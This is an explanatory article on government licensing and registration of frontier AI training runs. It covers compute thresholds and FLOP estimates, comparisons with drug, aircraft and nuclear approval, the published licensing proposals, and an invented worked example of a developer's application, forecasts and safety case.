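# Licensing and registration of frontier AI training: can governments withhold the right to build and use unsafe systems?

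## What is a training license, and why tie it to computing power?

A training license is a permission that a developer must get from a government before training an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a certain size. Proposals for these licenses cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. To make one, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Training can take months and use tens of thousands of specialized chips. People in the field call the chips' computing power, and often the chips themselves, "compute".

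In most countries, a company that can pay for a frontier training run may start it without anyone's consent, and a government that wants to stop the run has to find a law the company is breaking. A licensing law makes the run illegal until an official approves it. The developer has to make the case for approval and bears any losses from delay. If the agency is short of staff or can't decide, the run can't start. Blocking runs by default appeals to people who fear that nobody could recall a dangerous model once it exists, but it is also why people who distrust the agency object to licensing.

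### The ladder of control

Licensing is one of several ways a state can involve itself in AI development, and these differ mainly in what officials may refuse to allow.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What the government may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government about a data center, training run or model | Nothing; it can only punish silence or false statements |
| Registration | Enter the developer or model in an official register and keep the entry current | An incomplete or deceptive entry, but not an honest one |
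| License with conditions | Get permission first, then keep to its terms | The permission itself, which officials may deny, limit, suspend or revoke |
| Emergency order | Stop or restrict something the law otherwise leaves free | The continuation of a particular activity, once officials have grounds to act |
| Ban | Refrain | Everything the ban covers, to everyone, with no application to consider |

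A notification requirement gives officials information but no power to veto. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 worked this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its rules, which required a company that acquired a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and computing power. Stricter requirements also depend on such information, because courts can't punish a breach that nobody has noticed.

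Registration can come very close to licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a confidential government register to which developers would disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. The weights and the data themselves would stay with the company. That alone is only a duty to inform, but the proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would be punished, at a minimum, with removal from the register, after which the company could no longer lawfully sell its model. American administrative law treats registration as a form of license, because the U.S. Code (2020) defines "license" to include an agency permit, certificate, approval or registration, along with any "other form of permission".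 For the question of what a government can withhold, a more useful test is whether officials may refuse an honest and complete filing, which they may do under a license but not under the proposed registry.

Governments can easily move from lighter to stricter regulation because the same paperwork can serve at several levels. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines such a progression. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, the run could begin only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough and approved the safety case. After training, regulators would separately decide whether to authorize deployment, and could demand more tests or safeguards first.

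Unlike a license, an emergency order applies to activity already under way and requires no application. Officials must notice a problem, find a legal power that fits it and move quickly, and if they do nothing the activity continues. Sastry and colleagues describe one possible form, in which a regulator works with the company that owns the computers to shut down an offending AI system after an incident, much as authorities today take down the servers behind websites that sell illegal drugs. A ban doesn't require officials to spot each problem as it arises, but lawmakers have to describe in advance what they are forbidding. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid AI capabilities themselves or only the harmful acts a system carries out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said both should be forbidden.

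### Where control can attach

Any of these rules must also specify which activity it covers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a license would work at each stage. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers in which it lets others train models. OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A license could also apply to a developer's internal use of a model and to the publication of its weights. These two cases should be considered separately because refusing a license has unusual effects there.

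A government can withhold the chips needed for training before any particular model exists. Belfield suggests that governments let a company accumulate a large concentration of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. Such a rule is imprecise, because the same chips serve many models and customers, and most AI developers rent chips rather than own them. A rule on chips therefore tends to bring in a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large computing jobs.

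Refusing a training run withholds the right to build a particular model. Officials have to judge the model from forecasts because it does not exist yet, but this also means there is nothing to steal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the risk of theft or leaks before deployment as a main reason to license development as well as deployment, and suggests that a development license could require adequate security and a risk assessment before each new run. Smith makes the same point about data centers, arguing that if a cluster has serious security holes, a foreign state can take the finished model regardless of the rules on selling it.

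Internal use is easy to overlook because most product law starts to apply when a product leaves the factory. A developer can use a finished model internally without selling it, for instance to write software or to produce inventions that it then sells. Anderljung and colleagues observe that such use blurs the line between development and deployment. Sastry and colleagues argue that some dangers may be worse inside the company, where a model could more easily reach private code and its own weights. If a government refuses to license internal use, the company owns a model that it cannot legally run, even though it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The refusal is also hard to enforce, since a model can run inside a company without any outsider noticing.

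A license to deploy a model, meaning to make it available to people outside the company, is the kind most like the approval of a new drug. A developer that is refused one keeps its model and what it learned from building it, but cannot sell the model. Smith points out that the regulator may also refuse a deployment license because the developer trained the model carelessly. A government could therefore influence training without stopping any run in advance. But the threat of refusal works only on a company that wants to sell its model, and it does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

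Some developers publish the weights of their models, as Meta has done with its Llama series, so that anyone can download and alter them. Running one copy of a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips. A government can still forbid people to use a published model, but it has no practical way to find all the copies. Revoking a license after publication therefore does little, and control depends almost entirely on whether officials can refuse permission beforehand.

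Anderljung and colleagues also note that a license can cover either an activity, such as a single training run or release, or the company itself. Refusing a license for an activity stops only that activity, and the company can carry on with its other work. Revoking a company's license, as with a bank's, can close the business. That is a much stronger threat, which is one reason a regulator might hesitate to carry it out.

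### Why computing power

Building a model takes data, algorithms (the training methods and network design) and compute, and a government that wants to control the process has to control at least one of these. Data and algorithms are hard to control because once a researcher has published a dataset or method, others can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Building a model also takes skilled people, but they have civil liberties, and nobody can measure their talent very precisely. Compute is easier to control because chips are physical objects, and a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others.

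Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute on four properties. The first is that large computing clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like one Amazon's cloud division announced shortly before they wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Buildings that can take such loads need permits and power contracts, and they are visible in satellite images. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging a cable. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

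The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC relied. These figures date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed. Belfield compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

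An official may be unable to tell from outside whether a data center is training a frontier model, serving millions of users of an older one, or forecasting the weather. To find out, a regulator would need reports from the operator, which raise questions of privacy and trade secrets, or technical tools for tracking chips and their use.

These proposals use computing power in two ways, and the arguments for one do not automatically support the other. The state can stop a training run by cutting off access to chips, and it can use the amount of computing power to decide which models the law covers. A law can set such a threshold without restricting access to chips, for instance by requiring safety tests for every model trained with more computing power than the threshold and fining developers who don't comply.

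The number is the total count of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from the way a network learns. Each token first passes forward through the network, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A correction then passes backward, at a cost of about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

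6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act but falls short of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. The developer would have full duties under a rule that used the lower threshold and none under a rule that used the higher one. To cross the higher threshold with the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

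The estimate also relates the legal threshold to the number of chips a run uses and how long it takes. On a cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second (about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed), the example run would take 52 days. A developer has to know these figures before it starts because it must reserve and pay for the chips.

The strongest argument for using compute as the yardstick is that a license to train has to apply before training, when the size of the run is known but the model's abilities are not. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training, or even after deployment. At the Senate hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman called a compute threshold the easiest line to draw but was not sure it was the best. He preferred a test of what a model can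 do, such as helping to create new biological agents, and expected that a compute threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, judge thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary", and advise lawmakers to keep the power to change the metric as well as the cutoff.

A threshold is also politically attractive because it exempts nearly everyone. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and each of them only once or twice a year. He explicitly assumed that capability would keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. He accepts that the case for a compute threshold would be much weaker if algorithms improved fast enough or developers learned to spread a run over many small sites.

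### The proposals of 2023

AI licensing entered American politics on May 16, 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Asked for concrete reforms, he first proposed an agency that would license all AI work above some level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Senator Lindsey Graham had already compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build, and thought the prospect of losing their business would be a good incentive for companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, similar to drug approval.

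Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, though when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a scheme that would cover such a vast field. Altman replied that he was thinking of artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people at almost all intellectual tasks, rather than the models available then.

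*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared that July and gave the idea its fullest early statement. Anderljung and colleagues started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to secure compliance, with licensing as one option. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities and might be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen the companies that already dominate a market. A licensing requirement is least burdensome for firms that already have the chips, lawyers and security staff. The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could benefit from this advantage.

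Hadfield and colleagues published their registry proposal in the same month, presenting registration as a foundation for licenses that lawmakers could add later if they saw the need. Inside Global Tech reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a bipartisan framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023, and that its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The measure that took effect that autumn was Executive Order 14110, which called for reports from developers but gave officials no power to refuse a training run. The White House had rescinded that order by June 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues published their review for California.

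## What can product safety regulators refuse, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Senators and witnesses compared AI with drugs and nuclear plants in 2023. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, also made the drug comparison when he spoke of releasing new models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary review. His adviser David Sacks answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that the order rules out new licensing, as NewsBusters reported in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Also in June, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for rules modeled on aviation, under which the release of an unsafe model would be "blocked or reversed".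 In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's, Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

These people all describe some form of approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it in *An FDA for AI?* as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step.

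### Goods that need no permission

Most products, including treadmills, can go on sale in the United States without a regulator's approval. The company must meet any safety standard that exists for its product, and must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of a serious hazard. If the company refuses to recall a dangerous product, the commission generally has to prove its case at a hearing before it can order a recall. In April 2021 the commission warned parents about a Peloton treadmill after a child's death and dozens of other incidents. Peloton disputed the warning for more than two weeks before it agreed to a recall.

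Frontier models are in much the same position as treadmills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 proposal, points out that no federal law requires anyone to evaluate the models' risks before release.

Until 1938 American companies could sell new drugs on similar terms. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes the case that ended this. In 1937 a company dissolved a common strep medicine in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. It checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and shipped 633 crates. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

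### Drugs

A drug company needs the FDA's consent twice, before testing a drug on people and before selling it. To begin a trial, the company submits its laboratory and animal results with a trial plan, and it may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. To sell the drug, it needs explicit approval, so a late decision keeps the drug off the market. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a drug unless officials objected within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress began requiring explicit approval and proof that the drug worked.

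Human trials usually begin with a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to look for basic toxicity. Larger trials, eventually with thousands of patients, then test safety and benefit. This can take a decade. The company then submits the results, and FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide. The burden of proof is on the company throughout, so officials don't have to prove that a drug is harmful. The FDA must refuse it if the tests fail to show that it is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works.

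Refusal is common but often temporary. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014), by Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA, examined 302 applications for new types of drug that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt and almost three quarters in the end. The drugs that succeeded only later were delayed by a median of 435 days. These figures understate the regime's effect, because companies abandon most drugs during trials and never apply to sell them.

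The FDA's control weakens once a drug is on sale. It often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies, but a review of drugs approved in 2008, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. The agency can withdraw an approval, usually after offering the company a hearing. In October 2020 it proposed to withdraw approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit, but it did not issue the final order until April 2023. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that approval before sale is probably the strongest point of intervention, because companies have the most reason to comply when they want to enter the market.

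### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines designs and factories separately. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies. Each finished aircraft then needs its own certificate before it can enter service.

The manufacturer has to show that the design meets every applicable requirement, and the FAA has to find that it does. Large airliners must meet thousands of detailed requirements, many of which address a particular way a flight can go wrong. One is that a flight attendant must have a way to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. If a design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proves compliance with calculations, load tests on the ground and thousands of hours of flight tests. An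 application for a large airliner stays valid for five years, and some projects take longer. Refusals are rare because a manufacturer that fails a requirement normally changes the design and tries again.

The FAA has far more power over a product already in use than the FDA does. It can order airlines to inspect or repair an aircraft type, or stop flying it. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in January 2024 it grounded one version again after a panel blew out in flight. These orders work because every airliner is registered and too large to hide.

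Salvador bases his scheme for AI mainly on aircraft certification. He reports that only two people died on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (A collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025, but the airliner's design was not the cause.) The 737 MAX shows how the process can fail. Salvador notes that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the plane, and that it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Boeing later agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge.

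### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest precedent for a training license because it controls the building of a reactor as well as its use. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both together.

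An applicant must give the NRC reasonable assurance that the reactor will not endanger the public. It submits studies of the site, the design, possible accidents and the emergency plans, and it bears the burden of proof if anyone contests the license at a hearing. Reviews have often taken years. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined license for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

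Formal refusals are unusual, but two of them are relevant to AI. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with a novel reactor design, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The commission could not tell whether the design was safe, and under a licensing regime that was enough to refuse the application.

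The other refusal came much later in a project, after a utility had spent billions of dollars on its nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to let the utility operate the plant because the board doubted the quality of the contractors' work. The board reversed itself later that year after more inspections and hearings. Officials who refused to let a developer use a finished model would face similar pressure to relent.

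After licensing a plant, the NRC keeps inspectors there permanently. It can also order a shutdown, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room.

### What prior approval costs and prevents

Thalidomide is the standard example of what prior approval can prevent. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects caused by the drug. Salvador cites 17 cases in the United States, where an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it.

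The costs of drug regulation are harder to see because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced about 40 new types of drug a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed the fall largely to the 1962 law and argued that patients had lost more than they gained from it. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too.

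In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000. This is good evidence that slow review harms patients, but it doesn't show that they would be better off with no review at all.

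For AI, a long review could use up most of a model's commercial life. Salvador wrote in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. A ten-month review, the upper end of the FDA's range, would take between two fifths and four fifths of that time. Trump's 2026 order allows far less time for its voluntary review. An early version allowed up to 90 days, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell point out, however, that the main expense of approval regulation is the testing before the decision. A quick decision would therefore save an AI developer little if the required tests were long.

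Regulators can cut costs by exempting products that resemble older ones from full review. Most new medical devices that need FDA review take this lighter route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Devices that had taken the lighter route accounted for 71 percent, and devices with full approval for 19 percent. These figures show that devices that could seriously harm or kill people regularly reached patients without the stricter review. They don't prove that the lighter route is more dangerous per device, since far more devices take it. An AI regulator would face the same problem whenever a developer described a new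 model as a small update to an approved one. After several such updates, the model on sale might have little in common with the one that officials had examined.

### Where AI differs

An application to sell a drug names a disease, a dose and a group of patients. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack, and its developer can't list all its uses. AI Now therefore thinks the FDA's approach fits particular applications of AI better than the general models underneath them, for which listing every possible harm in advance may be impossible. AI Now also notes that the FDA already regulates some medical AI as devices. But approving applications one by one does nothing about a criminal who uses a general chatbot directly. Salvador proposes to certify the model itself for stated settings, such as a public website, and to consider only very large-scale harms.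 This would make the task smaller, but it would still be huge. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA never reviewed. But doctors are trained to judge those uses, and most people who use a chatbot have no expert to do that for them.

The lack of an agreed safety test is a more serious problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and estimate its probability. The FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell add that AI may cause harms nobody has thought of yet. As a warning, they cite the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier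 AI* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which the US government sorts into hazard categories with required safeguards. It proposes that federal agencies draw up a similar scale for AI within six months.

Defenders of approval answer that regulation can produce the missing knowledge. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The history supports this, since Congress demanded evidence in 1938, well before modern clinical trials were routine. The argument is less helpful to an official who has to decide on the first applications. If the tests are weak, the official must either refuse models that may be harmless or approve models without knowing much about them.

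AI models also change after approval. Developers retrain them, and customers connect them to new tools or adjust their weights, which can give them abilities the original lacked. Carpenter and Ezell ask when an altered model becomes a new product that needs a new approval. Regulators have partial answers. Aircraft manufacturers have to get major design changes approved, and the FDA lets makers of AI-based medical devices get planned changes approved in advance. Smith suggests that a license could require developers to keep monitoring a model's inputs and outputs after release. These measures all assume that the license holder controls the product, which it no longer does once it publishes the weights.

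An AI model can be easier to recall than a drug if it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it from every customer within hours. FDA inspectors in 1937 had to track down bottles of a dangerous drug. Recall is impossible once a model's weights are public or stolen, which is a reason to require approval earlier. The case for earlier approval is weaker for hosted models, where officials might reasonably accept more uncertainty at release if they could order a fast shutdown.

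Finally, an AI model can do harm before it becomes a product. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials mostly sits on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it. An unreleased model, by contrast, can be stolen or used internally. Drug companies also find it hard to sell an unapproved medicine in secret because doctors and insurers would notice, whereas internal use of a model involves no such outside parties. Salvador considers covert internal use one of the deepest obstacles to his scheme and relies partly on protected whistleblowers to address it.

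Regulating AI during development, when it could already cause harm, has some precedent. The FDA controls human trials because an experimental drug can injure the people who take it, and the NRC requires a license to build a reactor. Salvador's scheme likewise requires permission before training. But AI is harder to assess in advance, because developers can't work out a model's dangerous abilities from its design the way engineers can calculate how a reactor should behave in many kinds of accident. An official could still judge the data center's security before training and leave most questions about the model until it has been trained.

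### What an AI regulator could borrow

The feature of product approval that transfers best to AI is the regulator's power to refuse. AI Now observes that large technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. The threat of refusal is stronger when companies must apply repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Salvador expects the same of AI developers, whose models also go out of date quickly. He suggests that Boeing may have been more willing to evade the rules because aircraft manufacturers seek approval for new designs far less often.

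Permission in stages would also work well for AI, and regulators could use both of the FDA's default rules. A training run could go ahead unless officials objected within a fixed period, while release would require explicit approval. This would limit the harm done by a slow agency, but it would be a poor rule for anyone who thinks training is the most dangerous step.

An AI regulator could not copy the statistical methods of drug review, because it lacks decades of comparable cases. It also could not rely on doctors and insurers to catch its mistakes, as the FDA does. Some designs are therefore based on financial regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) discusses one modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

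Established approval regimes also follow a known procedure. In July 2026, after the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of use, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, judged that FDA-style approval would have been preferable, though it considers that system deeply flawed and unsuitable for AI. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with the White House in private.

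## How would an application to train a frontier model be decided?

The procedure for licensing a frontier training run exists mainly in proposals. These broadly share the same order of events: a developer files a plan, officials check it, training goes ahead under supervision, and experts test the finished model before the public can use it. The proposals differ on what the government should license and when it may refuse.

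### The published designs

Smith leaves lawmakers to choose between separate licenses for the data center, the training run and deployment, and a single license that the developer gets before it starts and keeps by meeting requirements at every stage. A single license means less paperwork, but the agency could refuse it only at the start, when officials know least. To stop the developer later, the agency would have to revoke the license.

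*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, has three licenses. Developers would need a training license for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for managing risks and shutting the system down. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the product's purpose. Cloud companies and data centers would need a compute license if they operate above 10^17 operations a second. About 100 H100 chips have that theoretical speed, but at realistic efficiency they would need almost eight years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run, so this license would cover many operators that could not train a frontier model on their own.

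Belfield would gradually tighten other duties as well as the duty to report a training run. Companies that now describe their security to the government would later have to meet a set standard. Data centers that report large computing jobs would have to accept audits. An auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and treat a late reply as a sign of an undeclared training run. Developers that share their own safety tests would also have to let outsiders run tests.

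The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, proposed a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed section by section in *RTFB* (2024). The bill would create four permits, for hardware, training, deployment and the possession of model weights. The possession permit is unusual because most designs control what a company does with a model, while this bill would make it illegal just to keep a high-risk model without permission.

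These designs combine licenses for the developer, the training run, the finished model and the data center, and each gives officials different evidence. Licensing the developer lets them judge its staff, its honesty and how well it has predicted what its past models could do. The model bill would score applicants partly on their reputation, and Mowshowitz objects that officials could use this to shut out newcomers or companies they dislike. A reputable company can also build a dangerous model. Officials have to rely on forecasts when they license a training run, but they can use test results when they license the finished model. A data center is the easiest to inspect, and one approval can cover many runs, but an inspection cannot show what a model trained there will be able to do. *Certified Safe* would let the agency approve a site in advance up to a stated security level, based on how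 capable an attacker the site can withstand.

### An invented application

Suppose a company called Wexford wants to train a model called W-5 under a law based on *Certified Safe*, which describes the procedure in the most detail. The company, the model and all their figures are invented.

**Filing.** Wexford first reports the computing power it expects to use: 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, in which the model learns from text, and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26 only because the law counts both stages. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also count both. The run would take 69 days on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

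At this stage the agency only needs to know who is training what, where and at what scale. Wexford already has this information. Wexford could cut its reinforcement learning to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay just under the threshold. *Certified Safe* would therefore let officials include runs slightly below the threshold and smaller runs with an unusual design.

**Before training**, Wexford applies for permission. Its application describes the model, its data and the training schedule, forecasts the model's abilities at several points during the run, and sets out safety measures and the data center's security.

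The forecast is the difficult part. Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with a formula such as

loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The developer estimates the other quantities from smaller runs. More parameters or more data bring the loss closer to E, the lowest value the formula allows. But officials want to know whether W-5 could break into a bank's computers, and a precise forecast of its loss doesn't tell them that. Some abilities appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

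Wexford therefore also has to predict results on particular tests. It forecasts that, on a test of breaking into simulated company networks, W-5 will complete 20 percent of the tasks a third of the way through training, 30 percent at two thirds and 40 percent at the end, give or take 8 points. It supports these figures with results from its earlier models. The agency has to decide whether the forecast is reasonable and whether the planned security suits a model of that ability.

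The company can't yet show that W-5 will be safe to release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) nevertheless describes approval regulation as requiring a safety case for release before development starts. Taken literally, this would require evidence that no applicant could honestly provide. Belfield more realistically asks for a case that the training run itself is acceptably safe. Wexford could argue that thieves are unlikely to get the weights, that its staff will notice unexpected abilities, and that they can stop the run.

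Even this could be a demanding standard. Belfield cites a scale from the research organization RAND that has five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. He wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. If a regulator had required the fourth level then, it would in effect have banned frontier training.

If the agency grants permission, Wexford saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, during training and tests them. Its testers first give each checkpoint some extra training, because without it the checkpoint may fail tasks that the finished model could do. At the first checkpoint, W-5 completes 24 percent of the network tasks, within the forecast range. At the second, it completes 51 percent, when Wexford had predicted at most 38.

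Under *Certified Safe*, the company now has to revise its forecast. The project's board, made up of officials and independent experts, can demand stronger security, and can pause training if it would not have approved the run on the new forecast. This gives developers a reason to predict accurately, since a forecast that is too low risks a pause and one that is too high means paying for unnecessary safeguards. A wide margin of error weakens that incentive. If Wexford had asked for 25 points instead of 8, the surprising result would have counted as a successful forecast. *Certified Safe* accepts wide margins for novel models, so the agency would have to resist them for other models.

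While training continues, the agency draws up the requirements for release. This saves time, but Wexford commits most of its money before it knows exactly what it will have to prove. Standard requirements in published regulations would reduce the uncertainty, but the agency could still add special conditions, and it would surely add one because of W-5's unexpected skill at breaking into networks.

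**The safety case.** Once W-5 is finished, Wexford has to argue that the model is safe for a particular use. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, a safety case covers a specific application in a specific environment and has to be kept up to date throughout the system's life. Wexford's case covers offering the model on a website where the company can watch how people use it, but would not cover publishing the weights.

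*Certified Safe* suggests setting out the argument as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, such as "releasing W-5 on this website will not significantly help criminals break into computer networks". The narrower claims below it each address one way criminals could get such help. Criminals might ask for it openly, trick the model into ignoring its rules, hijack a trusted customer's account or steal the weights. Each branch ends in evidence, such as the results of hiring experts to try to get past the safeguards.

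If W-5 had done badly on the network tests, Wexford could have argued that the model couldn't do much harm. Now the company has to base its argument on its safeguards, which is much harder to complete because an attacker needs only one route that Wexford overlooked.

Engineers developed safety cases for systems that follow a fixed specification and behave predictably, and AI models do neither. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing the system with a clearly defined baseline. For example, Wexford might show that W-5 is only slightly more useful to criminals than models already on sale. That claim is easier to test than a claim of absolute safety, but an agency that accepted it every time could approve a long series of small increases in danger.

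The board checks the case with full access to the model. It repeats some of Wexford's experiments, without telling the company in advance which ones, and adds its own tests.

The board can approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse. If the board finds that W-5 fails one requirement, Wexford may retrain the model or ask to release it more narrowly, for instance only to security companies whose identity Wexford has checked. Retraining would mean repeating many of the tests, so Wexford would probably prefer the narrower release. Approval with conditions is therefore likely to be common. The license lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal.

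A request to publish W-5's weights would probably fail. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, officials should not refuse such requests automatically, but the criteria for judging them include plans to monitor the model, shut it down and prevent harmful alterations. Mowshowitz points out that nobody can do these things once the weights are public, and concludes that the bill would in practice ban the publication of high-risk models.

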